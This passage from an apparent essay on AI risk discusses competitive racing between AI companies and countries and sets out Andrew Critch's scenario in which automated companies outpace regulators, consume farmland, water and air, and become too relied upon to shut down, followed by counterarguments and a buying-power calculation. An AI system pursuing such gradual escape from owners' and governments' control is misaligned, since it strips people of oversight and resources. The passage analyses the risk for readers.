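The same difference also counts against the pessimists. A lake with a hundred times as much weed is almost certainly worse for the fish, but AI could translate a hundred times as many documents or check a hundred times as many medical scans without hurting anyone. If people can make AI systems reliable and keep control of them, the industry could become enormous and still be safe. Examples from ecology can't show whether people will manage this, because ecology doesn't address whether a system does what its owners want.

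The physical limits on AI don't distinguish between harmful and harmless uses. A chip shortage slows a medical model and a bioweapons model alike.

### Competition between companies and countries

A company that is able to stop may not do so if stopping alone means losing to a competitor. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe companies and countries racing to build machines smarter than any person. Rollo quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that the AI industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. A company that believes its rivals are less careful can even tell itself that staying ahead is the safe choice.

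Competition pushes AI companies to grow quickly, and similar pressure may keep bacteria from evolving restraint. Governments can relieve the pressure on companies with a rule that binds every competitor, so that a careful company can slow down without falling behind. This is harder between countries, because each has to trust or check the others, but large data centres are easier to find than most weapons programmes.

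In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could end badly even if no single AI system rebelled. In his account, companies automate their management because those that do so outperform the rest. The automated companies then trade more and more with one another, making the materials, machines and software they all need. They are too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. Gradually they use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air. By the time people are sure that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

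People might not object early on, because they feel richer even as their power as customers shrinks. Suppose people buy 95 percent of what an economy produces, and automated companies buy the other 5 percent from one another. If people's purchases grow by 2 percent a year and the companies' by 20 percent, people still account for about half of all sales after 18 years, but only an eighth after 30. Their purchases rise by about 80 percent over those 30 years, so they get little warning until the companies begin to outbid them for land, water or energy.

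A weak point in Critch's account is that people own the companies. Shareholders need air and water too, and they could tell their managers, human or automated, to stop long before either ran out. Governments could also tax the companies or put farmland and rivers off limits, as many already do with national parks. Critch's outcome would require the automated companies to stop following their owners' wishes, or the owners and governments to keep delaying because each feared falling behind.

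The second of these is easy to imagine because governments have responded in much the same way to carbon dioxide. An owner who sold shares in protest would just transfer them to someone else, and a country that restricted its automated companies might see its neighbours grow richer and better armed. In the calculation above, people have most of the buying power for the first 18 years, when the reason to use it is least obvious.
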